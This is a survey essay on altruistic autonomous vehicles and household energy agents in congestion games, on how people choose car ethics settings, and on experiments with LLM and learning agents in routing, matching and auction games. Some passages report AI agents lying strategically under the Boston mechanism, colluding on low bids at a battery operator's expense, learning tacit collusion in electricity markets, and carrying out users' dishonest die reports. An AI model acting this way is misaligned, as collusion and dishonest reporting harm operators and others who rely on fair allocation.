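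Many road networks aren't series-parallel. The simplest exception has two routes with a link between their midpoints. This is the layout behind *Braess's paradox*, in which opening a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Yi and Wei added a direct road to this layout and calculated how total travel time changes as the share of fully altruistic autonomous cars grows. With one set of travel times for the roads, the total rises until the share reaches about 5%.

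Even at its peak, though, total travel time is less than 0.1% above its starting point. The paper's numbers imply that a selfish driver's trip falls from about 13.9 minutes to about 13.7, while an altruist on the direct road takes about 18.3. The time the altruists lose nearly cancels out the time everyone else saves, but each altruist's trip is about a third longer, while everyone else's is only 1% shorter.

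Yi and Wei derive a test for this harm when delays are linear and altruists are few. The test adds the extra time an altruist spends on her new route to the resulting change in selfish drivers' combined time. If the sum is positive, total travel time rises. In the example, an altruist spends an extra 4.41 minutes and saves the others a combined 4.38, so the total rises slightly. Yi and Wei also show that altruists have no effect if every route takes equally long when empty and delays on all roads grow with the same power of traffic. Altruists and selfish drivers then rank the routes in the same order, so they choose routes the same way.

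### How much the worst cases matter

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) proved in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that in any game that reaches the worst-case bound exactly, every driver is indifferent between her equilibrium route and her route in the best arrangement. They conclude that such games need fine-tuning and are probably rare.

Their model has selfish drivers who may pay tolls. Marginal-cost tolls make them behave like full altruists, so the theorem also covers populations with a uniform altruism level. The three drivers on their detours are an example. The first driver to go direct saves one minute but adds one minute to the others' combined time, so a tiny reward would be enough to move her. After that, the second driver can cut the total travel time from 27 minutes to 21 by going direct, and the third can cut it to 9, so neither needs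 a reward.

The theorem is less informative about situations nearly as bad as the worst case. Hill and colleagues measure how firmly drivers prefer their equilibrium routes by adding up what each would lose by switching alone to her route in the best arrangement, then dividing the sum by total travel time. For selfish drivers with linear delays, an older bound on inefficiency that they cite falls from 2.5 when this figure is zero to about 2.2 when it is 0.1. Drivers can therefore have a real preference for their routes in an equilibrium that is still very inefficient. Very inefficient equilibria are easier to disturb, but they aren't necessarily rare.

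The theorem also doesn't cover mixtures of altruists and selfish drivers, which Hill and colleagues leave to future work. The three-road example doesn't depend on exact ties. If road 1 takes 1.99 hours instead of 2 and road 3 takes 1.01 instead of 1, the altruists strictly prefer road 1 and the selfish drivers strictly prefer road 2. The bad outcome is then the only equilibrium, with an average trip of 1.495 hours instead of 1.01. The harm from partial altruism is therefore more robust than the harm from uniform altruism, at least on this network.

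Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, relaxed the assumption that drivers always take the quickest route, allowing each driver's route to be slower than the quickest by a small fraction ε. If delays grow with at most the d-th power of traffic, total travel time can then be higher or lower than in an exact equilibrium by a fraction of roughly √(dε). When ε is 1%, that is about 10% for linear delays and 20% for delays that grow with the fourth power of traffic.

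This limits what anyone can conclude from small predicted effects. Real drivers surely misjudge their travel times by more than 1%, and on some networks that alone could change the total a hundred times as much as the altruists did in Yi and Wei's example. But on a series-parallel network, such as the three-road one, a tolerance of ε can increase the total by at most ε, so small errors can't explain the 50% rise there.

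The result also suggests a milder kind of altruism. Cheng and Jiang join ten copies of Pigou's two roads end to end. Selfish drivers always take the fast road and need 10 hours. If a navigation app has each driver take the slow road exactly once, with a tenth of them doing so in each copy, everyone needs 9.1 hours. The quickest route then takes 9 hours, so each driver makes the same small sacrifice, a trip about 1% longer than the quickest one, and still arrives 9% sooner than before. But the drivers need an app to spread them evenly, since the gain would shrink if they all took the slow road in the same copy.

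### What this means for fleets and operators

According to a result by Sekar and others, which the 2020 paper on partial altruism uses, selfish drivers on series-parallel networks are never worse off as a group when other drivers become altruistic. Any harm therefore falls on the altruists. If a company sells cars with an altruistic mode, that mode could make its customers' trips longer without helping anyone, and the customers would have no easy way to find out.

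A fleet can avoid some of this by anticipating how other drivers will react. The altruists in the three-road example go wrong because they take everyone else's route as given. If their cars committed to staying on road 2, the selfish drivers would stay on road 3 and the average would remain an hour. The advantage comes from moving first and being predictable, and central control alone doesn't provide it. Yi and Wei prove that, if delays are convex and the fleet and drivers choose at the same time, a controller who routes all the altruistic cars to minimise total travel time reaches the same equilibria as cars that decide separately.

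The best evidence from real street maps is a set of simulations by Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They let human drivers in Ingolstadt and Provins settle into their usual routes, then replaced some of them with autonomous cars that learned by trial and error. Each car's reward was

reward = −(own travel time) − β · (delay caused to all other vehicles)

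where β sets the weight on other vehicles. To measure the delay that a car caused, the researchers ran the same day again without it.

When 40% of cars in Ingolstadt were autonomous and selfish, other vehicles' trips became 1.7% longer. When the autonomous cars also considered the delay they caused others, the increase fell to 1.1%, and their own trips became shorter too. This is probably because the "others" include the rest of the fleet, so the autonomous cars also delay each other less. If so, the owner of a large fleet has a selfish reason to choose a moderately altruistic setting. When the cars gave too much weight (β) to others' delay, both they and traffic as a whole did worse.

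The human drivers in these simulations stopped adapting once the autonomous cars arrived, which removes the process that caused the harm on the three roads, where selfish drivers moved into the space that altruists had left. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) simulated drivers who did respond. When altruistic cars spread onto less attractive routes, some human drivers moved to a route that had become quicker. People in some parts of the network lost time, while others gained time or were unaffected. A citywide average can hide these differences, so an operator should also check the results for each origin-destination pair.

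The computation needed to measure the delays is another obstacle. With 400 cars and 10,000 simulated days, removing each car in turn every day takes 4 million extra runs. Psarou and colleagues reduced the number by doing this only for the cars whose route choices changed total travel time most, and got similar results.

These findings suggest that an operator shouldn't ask for as much altruism as possible. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) treats the altruism level as a setting to tune. For cars joining a motorway, it derives which shares of altruistic vehicles and which levels of altruism reduce total delay. It also derives the safest level of altruism when the vehicles measure delay inaccurately.

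The evidence partly supports both letting users choose and imposing a common rule. When the network is series-parallel and every route is open to everyone, users can choose selfishness or full altruism without any risk that more altruists will increase total travel time. Elsewhere, a common rule has an advantage, because the harm in the three-road example comes from mixing selfish and altruistic drivers. If every driver is fully altruistic and controls a negligible share of traffic, traffic reaches its optimum on any network. But a common rule takes years to reach every car, and until then the population is still mixed.

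### Whether the same holds for power grids

The theorems about congestion also apply to electricity use that fits their assumptions. Suppose many electric-car owners each charge for one hour a night at the same power, and the price in each hour rises linearly with demand. Each hour is then like a single road, and altruists bring the worst equilibrium closer to the best. If charging takes four hours without a break, a session that starts at ten overlaps with one that starts at eleven. The sessions are then like overlapping routes, so the relevant bound is the one that rises from 2.5 to 3 with altruism.

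Altruism may also have nothing to improve. In the appliance-scheduling game mentioned earlier, every selfish equilibrium already minimises the utility's cost.

Grids also have a problem that roads mostly lack, because each user's share of some costs falls as more people share them. Chen and colleagues model this with players who choose facilities and split the cost of each equally with its other users. With n players who all have altruism level *a*, the worst equilibrium can cost n/(1 − a) times the minimum. For ten households, that is 10 times the minimum if they are selfish and 20 times if their altruism level is 0.5.

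Suppose the ten households share an old generator that costs 20 a month, although a battery costing 1 a month could serve them all. Each pays 2. A household that switched to the battery alone would save 1, but the other nine would have to pay 2 more between them. At an altruism level of 0.5, the harm to the neighbours exactly cancels the saving, so every household keeps using the generator. Selfish households would switch. Similarly, a household might decide against solar panels because it worries that its neighbours would have to pay more for the shared wires. As with the three drivers, altruism only discourages households from switching on their own, and all ten would gain if they agreed to switch together.

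These are applications of general theorems, and none of the simulations described here tests altruistic households on a real grid. Such a test would have to include the capacity limits of cables and transformers, which can fail outright when overloaded, whereas the delays in these models only rise smoothly.

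## Whether cooperative settings survive when people can choose

Theorems about altruism and congestion take the number of altruistic drivers as given. If users choose their own ethics settings, that number depends on which settings they pick and whether they keep them after seeing what others do. Researchers have often asked people which setting they would pick, mostly in crash scenarios. It is harder to study how long people would keep a considerate setting, and the most direct treatment so far is a mathematical model.

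### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys, run between June and November 2015 with 1,928 American participants in total. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval of the sacrifice depended on how many pedestrians it would save. In the second survey, only 23% approved when it would save just one.

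People were much less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. Their median likelihood of buying a car was 19 out of 100 if it would sacrifice them both and 50 if it would protect them. In the fourth, 267 people divided 100 points between several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to have and 33 as a car to buy.

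Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting relies on this pattern, but the surveys found little support for a mandate. In the fifth survey, average agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, people put their likelihood of buying a driverless car at 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but could also lead to more deaths if it delays the switch to safer cars. Hardly any respondents in 2015 had ever sat in a driverless car, and Bonnefon and colleagues add that these attitudes, formed at the start of a public debate, may not last.

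In 2017, Kopecky, Jirout Košová and colleagues put similar choices to 2,769 mostly Czech volunteers (*How virtue signalling makes us better*, 2022). A selfish car protects its passengers regardless of harm to others, an altruistic car minimises deaths, and a conservative car never changes course if that would kill someone, even to save more people.

| What participants chose | Selfish | Altruistic | Conservative |
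|---|---|---|---|
| Their own car, in secret | 45.2% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Their own car, with the type visible to all | 30.0% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| A car for their child, in secret | 66.6% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| The only legal type, in a secret vote | 20.6% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| The only legal type, in a public vote | 17.1% | 69.9% | 13.0% |

Two thirds of the Czech participants would vote for a law that the Americans seemed to reject, but the two groups answered different questions. The Americans said whether the government should regulate at all, while the Czechs said which type they would vote for if only one would be legal. Someone can dislike mandates and still want a mandate to minimise deaths if there has to be one.

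Choices changed considerably when everyone could see a car's type. Of the people who then chose the altruistic car, 24% had chosen the selfish one in secret. Kopecky and colleagues would prefer the state to decide which types are allowed. If the state leaves the choice to buyers, the researchers want each car to carry a hard-to-fake display of its type, such as coloured stripes. They oppose a higher tax on selfish cars because the rich could simply pay it.

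Visibility may have a smaller effect in real life. All five questions appeared on one page, so participants could see that the researchers were comparing secret choices with public ones. The participants were also mostly students and graduates, and their answers had no consequences for them.

Crashes in which somebody must die are also a poor guide to everyday settings, where being considerate usually means losing a few minutes or accepting a little extra risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked Germans to use a 99-step control to position a driverless car between two other vehicles. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

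On average, participants kept further from the vehicle with more people in it, by about two steps for each extra passenger. They did this almost as much when they imagined sitting in the driverless car as when it was empty, even though moving away from the middle raised their own risk of dying. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain death. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), most participants likewise programmed their car to save five pedestrians rather than the driver, but the choice depended on the risk of injury.

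The sacrifice in the German survey was small. Even with five people on one side and one on the other, the average shift was only about eight steps, and the risk rises slowly near the middle. More than half of the 4,104 participants failed the control questions, and the remaining 1,807 may no longer represent the country. Still, the result is encouraging for traffic jams and power peaks, where most sacrifices are also small.

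### Programming a machine instead of acting

A user who sets up an agent decides in advance what she would otherwise decide on the spot. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that deciding in advance makes people more cooperative. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the first experiment had 96 American participants, who each played ten rounds with three others. In each round, their cars stopped and they chose whether to turn on the air conditioning, which was more comfortable but worse for the environment. Half decided on the spot and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off more often, regardless of how selfish or generous they rated themselves.

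*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) reports that the researchers had expected the opposite. Earlier work on people who act through human representatives had suggested that machines might make their users more selfish. De Melo and colleagues attribute the result to planning ahead, which makes immediate rewards seem less important.

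Carne's *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes five experiments with 1,225 participants in total. The effect on cooperation persisted when people could reprogram their cars during the game, and it also appeared in an abstract game without cars. But participants adjusted their programs to how others behaved, so an owner who programs a considerate car may not keep it that way among selfish ones.

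A Chinese study, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, also found that people cooperated more when they programmed the car in advance. When the car came with a program people could change, a more cooperative starting program led to more cooperation in the end. A manufacturer could therefore encourage considerate settings by making them the default, without forbidding others.

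Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, studied a game that resembles a block of flats sharing solar panels and a battery. Six players each start with 40 units of money and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone has a 90% chance of losing it.

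Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played directly, compared with 13 of 15 when they picked an agent to play for them and 7 of 8 when they customised one. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that agents help because they stick to the plan, while a person may stop contributing when others contribute too little. But with so few groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. Payoffs also varied more among players who used agents, so some of them may have made up for others who contributed less.

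### When delegation makes people less honest

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people may behave worse through a machine. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as the number they reported each time, so reporting a six for every roll paid most. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways:

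- *Rules.* They said what to report for each possible roll.
- *Examples.* They chose a set of past reports for the machine to learn from, which was honest, partly dishonest or always six.
- *A goal.* They turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In the first study, of 597 people, about 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. Among those who delegated, the share fell to about 75% with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. Delegation was optional in a second study of 801 people, and the results were similar among those who chose it.

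The figure for the dial needs care because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who chose at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared how much people inflated their reports, so the way they counted honest participants doesn't explain those findings.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she never asked the machine to lie, whereas anyone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" can see that she is lying. In a further study, people chose between agents whose past reports they could see, and they preferred dishonest ones.

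De Melo's and Köbis's results differ partly because the temptations differ. Air conditioning is most tempting to someone sitting in a hot car, so deciding earlier makes it easier to resist. A false report pays the same whenever a person decides to make it. People hold back mostly because lying is uncomfortable, and they can avoid that discomfort by delegating to a machine. Delegation also could not have made people much more honest, since nearly everyone who reported their own rolls was already honest.

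The instructions differ too. De Melo's participants decided whether the air conditioning would be on or off, so they could see when their program was selfish. Of Köbis's three methods, rules are the closest to this, and they reduced honesty the least. But they still lowered it from 95% to 75%, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation. None of these experiments varied both the temptation and the type of instruction, so they don't show how much each matters.

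This gives road and grid operators a reason to look closely at how agents ask users for their ethics settings. A driver who moves a slider marked "arrive sooner" can delay strangers without deciding to. The choice is harder to overlook if the car asks directly whether it should let others merge in heavy traffic. The ethical knob also makes the choice clear, because anyone who selects its egoistic mode knows what they are asking for.

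### How a cooperative AI can erode its own support

These studies record what people choose at one moment or over a few rounds. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models what might happen over a much longer time. Dan Hendrycks had earlier argued that competition may favour AI systems with fewer moral constraints, because they can behave well when that is profitable and still take other profitable actions. In Ao and Wu's model, a moral constraint makes an AI attractive, but the AI still eventually disappears.

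People meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. For example, two drivers might each either take turns at a merge or push in. With Ao and Wu's illustrative numbers, a player's payoffs are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Selfish players care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. The rest are *conditional cooperators*, who cooperate if they think the other player is likely enough to cooperate. They get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both cooperate, which makes mutual cooperation worth 6 to them. Neither player can see the other's type.

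Suppose first that there is no AI and the other player cooperates with probability p. A conditional cooperator gets 6p by cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) by defecting, so she cooperates only if p is at least 1/2. Selfish players never cooperate, so cooperation requires conditional cooperators to make up at least half the population. If they make up a third, everyone defects and earns 1.

Each player picks one of two AIs to act for them. A restricted AI can only cooperate, while an unrestricted one can cooperate or defect. Each player sees the other's choice of AI before acting. A conditional cooperator with an unrestricted AI will cooperate with a player who has a restricted one, because she knows it can't exploit her.

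Suppose nobody has adopted the restricted AI yet. A conditional cooperator who adopts it gains 5 when she meets another conditional cooperator, because mutual defection worth 1 becomes mutual cooperation worth 6. When she meets a selfish player, she loses 1, because she gets 0 instead of 1. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, adopting is worthwhile when

5x > 1 − x

which means that x must be above 1/6. The restricted AI can therefore start cooperation in a population with far fewer conditional cooperators than the half it would otherwise need.

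Not all of them adopt it, however. A restricted AI cooperates with everyone, so a conditional cooperator gains nothing by having one herself when she meets another. Her gain comes only from those who have not adopted it, and it shrinks as more people do. At a share of 1/3, adoption stops at 60%, where the expected gain and loss are equal. The average payoffs, leaving out the extra satisfaction, are then:

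| | Share of population | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators with the restricted AI | 20% | 1.00 |
| Conditional cooperators with the unrestricted AI | 13% | 1.40 |
| Selfish players | 67% | 1.80 |

Much as in Pigou's road example, players who commit to cooperating earn no more than they did when everyone was selfish, while selfish players benefit most. Conditional cooperators earn 1.16 on average, which is 0.64 less than selfish players.

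Ao and Wu assume that a type with higher payoffs slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls, and so does adoption. When they make up 1/4 of the population, 40% of them use the restricted AI, and at 1/5 only 20% do. As their share approaches 1/6, adoption approaches zero, and everyone goes back to defecting. Without the restricted AI, their share would have stayed at 1/3, because everyone would have defected and earned the same.

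In this example, the restricted AI still keeps the population's average payoff above 1 for as long as anyone uses it, because every meeting that involves a restricted AI produces a total payoff of at least 5, compared with 2 when both sides defect. But the population permanently loses half of its conditional cooperators. That loss would matter if something else, such as better information about whom to trust, could later have led them to cooperate.

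Without any AI, the share of conditional cooperators also falls if they are numerous enough to cooperate, because selfish players exploit them in the same way, but it falls only to about 1/2. The restricted AI lets cooperation continue below that point, so their share keeps falling.

### Hidden restrictions, loopholes and refusals

A restricted AI is less useful if others can't see it. If each player notices the other's AI only half the time, conditional cooperators adopt the restricted one only when they make up more than 1/3 of the population, instead of 1/6. Their share then stops falling earlier, so more of them remain. Greater visibility therefore makes cooperation possible in more populations, but it also lets the share of selfish players grow for longer.

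This complicates Kopecky and colleagues' case for visible labels. In their survey, people chose considerate cars more often when others could see their choice, probably because they cared about their reputation. In Ao and Wu's model, a visible restriction affects only how the other player acts in that meeting. If a good reputation also brought considerate drivers later benefits, such as more cooperation from their neighbours, these could offset part of what they lose to selfish drivers.

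A loophole has the opposite effect from poor visibility. Suppose the restriction fails 20% of the time and leaves the user free to choose. Conditional cooperators still cooperate when they see a restricted AI, since it will probably cooperate. But its user can sometimes defect, which makes the AI slightly more attractive, so people keep adopting it until conditional cooperators fall to 1/7 of the population. With these payoffs, the result holds as long as the restriction fails less than a third of the time.

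Letting players refuse a meeting could stop the decline. Suppose that if either player refuses, both get a fixed payoff below 3 but above the 0 that an exploited player gets. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the restricted AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Even selfish players adopt it, because nobody would deal with them otherwise. Everybody earns 3, so neither type has an advantage.

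But other equilibria exist, and the right to refuse can make things worse for conditional cooperators. Suppose a refusal gives both sides 0.5 and only a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators. They could all use the restricted AI and refuse to deal with selfish players, who use the unrestricted one. Conditional cooperators would then earn 0.75 on average and selfish players 0.95, because two selfish players who meet get 1 each rather than 0.5. Without the right to refuse, nobody would adopt the restricted AI with so few conditional cooperators, and both types would earn the same.

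On a road or grid, refusing means staying at home or disconnecting, which is usually worse than being exploited. Nobody would then use the right to refuse, so Ao and Wu's original model applies.

An operator could make refusal possible in part of the system, for example by reserving a lane for cars with a considerate setting, but the setting would then be mandatory in that lane.

### Random meetings and inherited values

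Random pairing describes motorway merging reasonably well, because drivers seldom meet twice. It fits a neighbourhood less well, because neighbours meet repeatedly and can treat an inconsiderate household as it treats them. It doesn't fit route choice, because a driver who leaves the fast road helps everyone still on it at once, whether or not they can see her setting.

The decline also depends on cooperators meeting selfish people often enough. Suppose half of all meetings are between people of the same type and the rest are random. If conditional cooperators make up a third of the population, two thirds of their meetings are with each other. If they all cooperate, they earn 2 on average and selfish players earn 1.67, so the cooperators gain ground. They also wouldn't need the restricted AI, because they can cooperate without it when half of their meetings are with each other. An energy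 pool that like-minded households choose to join might come close to this level of sorting, but a city's road network would not.

The assumption that values spread through material payoffs is harder to defend. People might copy those who do better, but a driver can't easily see whether selfish drivers save more time over a year, and saving a few minutes a day seems unlikely to change anyone's morals. Parents, friends and laws also shape what people think they owe to others. Ao and Wu say only that values change more slowly than behaviour, so their model can't show whether the decline would take ten years or several generations.

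If values don't change, the restricted AI survives. At a share of 1/3, 60% of conditional cooperators would keep using it indefinitely, since none of them could do better by switching. Selfish drivers would still gain more from it than its users, but that alone wouldn't make anyone give it up. An operator with such a population could let users choose and still get some lasting cooperation.

People could also become less cooperative much faster than in the model, without any change in who earns more. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado et al. (2023) had people drive small robotic cars over the internet. They found that automatic safety systems could weaken the norm of giving way in turn, because drivers left the coordination to the machine. If that happens on real roads, a considerate setting might reduce its own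 support because its users no longer practise being considerate.

Ao and Wu also assume that conditional cooperators will cooperate with an AI that can't defect. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 1,152 participants played social dilemmas with AI agents and could exchange messages with them. Participants cooperated with agents designed to be fair about as often as people do with one another, but less often with agents designed to be cooperative. If only half of conditional cooperators returned a restricted AI's cooperation, people would start adopting it only at a share of 1/3, the same as when only half of them notice the restriction.

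## Whether AI agents behave as the models assume

An equilibrium predicts where choices will settle only if agents notice better options and take them. Researchers have tested whether two kinds of AI agents do this. Learning agents play a game thousands of times and come to favour whatever has worked. Language-model agents read a written description of the game and reply with a choice. Both kinds sometimes reach outcomes that no equilibrium model predicts.

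### A warning that jammed one road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 copies of the language model GPT-5.4-mini a daily choice between two identical roads. If n of N drivers pick a road, the trip takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split is therefore an equilibrium, in which every trip takes an hour. They tested four different daily messages, each in ten runs of 60 rounds. The agents also knew how long their own recent trips had taken.

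| Daily message | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may switch to that road | 95 |

Without a message, almost every agent changed roads each morning and the jam moved with them, as happens with car chargers that all respond to the same price. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road. When 47 of the 50 agents are on one road, their trip takes 95 minutes, and any one of them could cut its own trip to 26 minutes by switching. Hardly any did, even when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds, probably because each copy expected the others to switch. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, although a model's explanation may not reflect how it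 chose.

The effect depends on the model. The warning pushed Claude Haiku and Gemini in the same direction but didn't lock them onto one road. GPT-5.4-mini also didn't lock completely onto one road when the researchers turned on its reasoning mode. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) describes an earlier 20-day experiment in which language-model travellers did reach equal travel times on two routes.

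Warning only some of the agents shortened the average trip. In groups of 20, it took 71 minutes when everyone saw yesterday's travel times, but 65 when five agents got the tip and warning instead. Traffic spread out because the agents weren't all responding to the same information, as happens on Pigou's roads when some drivers don't know which road is faster.

Twelve groups of 20 people, by contrast, stayed close to an even split, with or without the warning. In 24 mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. Selfish drivers similarly fill the space that altruists leave, but these agents weren't avoiding the road out of altruism. A user with such an agent would spend half an hour a day longer travelling than neighbours who drove themselves.

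### Who loses when some agents learn faster

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulated 200 learning agents, half starting from each of two places, for 10,000 rounds and repeated each simulation 40 times. After each trip, an agent moves its estimate of the route's travel time towards the time the trip took. Its *learning rate* is the fraction of the gap it closes. If two agents expect a trip to take 30 minutes and it takes 39, an agent with a rate of 1/3 now expects 33 minutes and one with a rate of 1/15 expects 30.6, leaving aside a term for future trips. The two groups had these rates in the most unequal simulations.

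The first network was a version of Braess's paradox. Opening a link that takes no time to cross should raise the average trip from 1.5 units of time to 2, because in equilibrium everyone uses the link. Agents with equal learning rates settled between the two figures, so their trips were shorter than in equilibrium. When the rates differed, the faster learners' trips stayed shorter than the slower learners'.

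Michailidis and colleagues measure efficiency with the *price of learning*, which is the total travel time at a given moment divided by the lowest possible total. It was about the same on this network whether or not the learning rates were equal. An operator who looked only at total travel time would therefore miss the inequality.

The second network was a simplified Amsterdam metro. Equilibrium analysis predicts that the North–South line, which opened in 2018, and a possible further link would each narrow the gap between travellers from the west and the east. In the simulations, western travellers could stay worse off than predicted after the North–South line was added if eastern travellers learned faster. After the further link was added, some populations with unequal learning rates never reached the equilibrium. On a real network, people whose software updates slowly, or who have none,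 are likely to be worse off.

### Whether agents see that honesty is best

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested how agents report their preferences when a rule assigns people to places. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places, such as students and schools, and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, setting and set of preferences. Each agent knew everyone's preferences and priorities, which made lying as easy as possible.

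The same rules could assign charging slots. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the ten o'clock slot most, and Ana has priority for it. Ben's second choice is midnight, where he has priority over Carla, who wants midnight most. Under the *Boston mechanism*, the operator first gives each slot permanently to the highest-priority user who ranks it first, then considers second choices. If Ben ranks the slots honestly, he loses ten o'clock to Ana, and Carla already has midnight by the time his second choice is considered. He would get midnight if he falsely ranked it first.

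Under *deferred acceptance*, the applicant with the highest priority holds a slot only provisionally. Ben can ask for ten o'clock, lose it and still take midnight from Carla, so he has no reason to lie about his preferences. This rule is strategyproof for users, but it can leave them with worse slots than necessary, because sometimes a user keeps someone else out of a slot and then loses it too. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* cancels priorities that have this effect and runs the procedure again. Users get better slots overall, but some can now gain by lying.

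| Rule | Strategyproof | Honest agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Users choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The comparison with people is rougher in the last row because the instructions differed, but the agents still seem to have understood these rules better than people do. Some named the mechanism or its best strategy unprompted.

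The exception was *top trading cycles*, a strategyproof rule under which users effectively swap their priorities. Gemini's honesty rate under this rule was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, even though the latter can reward lying. An agent can still lie by mistake under a strategyproof rule and get its user a worse slot. Operators could therefore reasonably prefer a simple rule to a more complex one, and tell agents plainly that honesty is best.

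Under the Boston mechanism, agents lied often and usually got a better place than if everyone had been honest. People lie under this rule too, but in experiments they often miss the best lie. A loophole that does little harm among people could thus become more harmful when agents report for them. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the agents' lies often backfired. However, Hoshino and colleagues compared each result with a market in which everyone was honest, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each agent's own lie.

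In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested two Llama models in a second-price auction, with 30 trials for each. The bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and the bidder who valued it most won every time. One model's winning bid was 90 in all 30 trials, but the other's was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. These errors were harmless because every winning bid was above 65, but a bid of 75 would have lost the item to a rival who bid 80.

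### Bargaining and bidding for shares

Albayaydh and Zhao also had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite values. If each takes all of the good it prefers, their combined value is 400, the maximum. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75%. In free conversation the agents averaged 68% and 71% of the maximum, counting failed talks as zero. With a fixed format for offers, they reached 76 to 84%. Two home controllers might likewise split the power evenly at both six and eight o'clock, even though one household needs it at six and the other at eight.

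Agents in Hoshino and colleagues' study also did worse when they had to negotiate. When the software paired them at random to talk, at most 60% of trials in any set-up ended in a stable result, meaning that no applicant and place would both prefer each other to the matches they got. With deferred acceptance, at least 86% of trials ended in a stable result.

The *Kelly mechanism* replaces negotiation with bids. Each user gets a share of the resource proportional to their bid and pays what they bid. Suppose two households share a battery, and each values the battery's whole output at £2. In equilibrium, both bid 50p, get half the output and gain 50p. If both bid 10p, each still gets half but gains 90p. The low bids are hard to sustain, though, because a household that alone raised its bid to about 35p would get 78% of the output and gain £1.21.

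Selfish bidding can also waste some of the resource's value. If one household values the whole output at £2 and the other at £1, the first gets only two thirds of it in equilibrium, and the total value is £1.67 instead of £2. The loss never exceeds a quarter of the maximum.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro play this game. Agents that were told to think only about the current round played the selfish equilibrium. In another version, two agents with equal valuations reached low bids in three successive trials of ten rounds each. But the prompt for that version told them that lower bids would benefit them all, made low bids the goal and advised them to punish a rival who exploited them, so the agents didn't come up with this strategy themselves.

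Yao and colleagues count only the bidders' payoffs, so they treat the low bids as the social optimum. In the battery example, though, the households get the same power either way, and their extra 80p comes from the operator. If the operator needs that money to maintain the battery, the low bids are collusion.

The agents stopped coordinating when their valuations differed a lot, and played erratically when they could see only the total of everyone's actions. An operator that publishes only totals may therefore make collusion harder.

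### Electricity sellers that learn to keep prices high

*Tacit collusion* means keeping prices or profits high without an agreement to do so. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulates four generators that sell power on a seven-node grid and learn from experience what to bid. Each generator sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every node, but not its rivals' bids.

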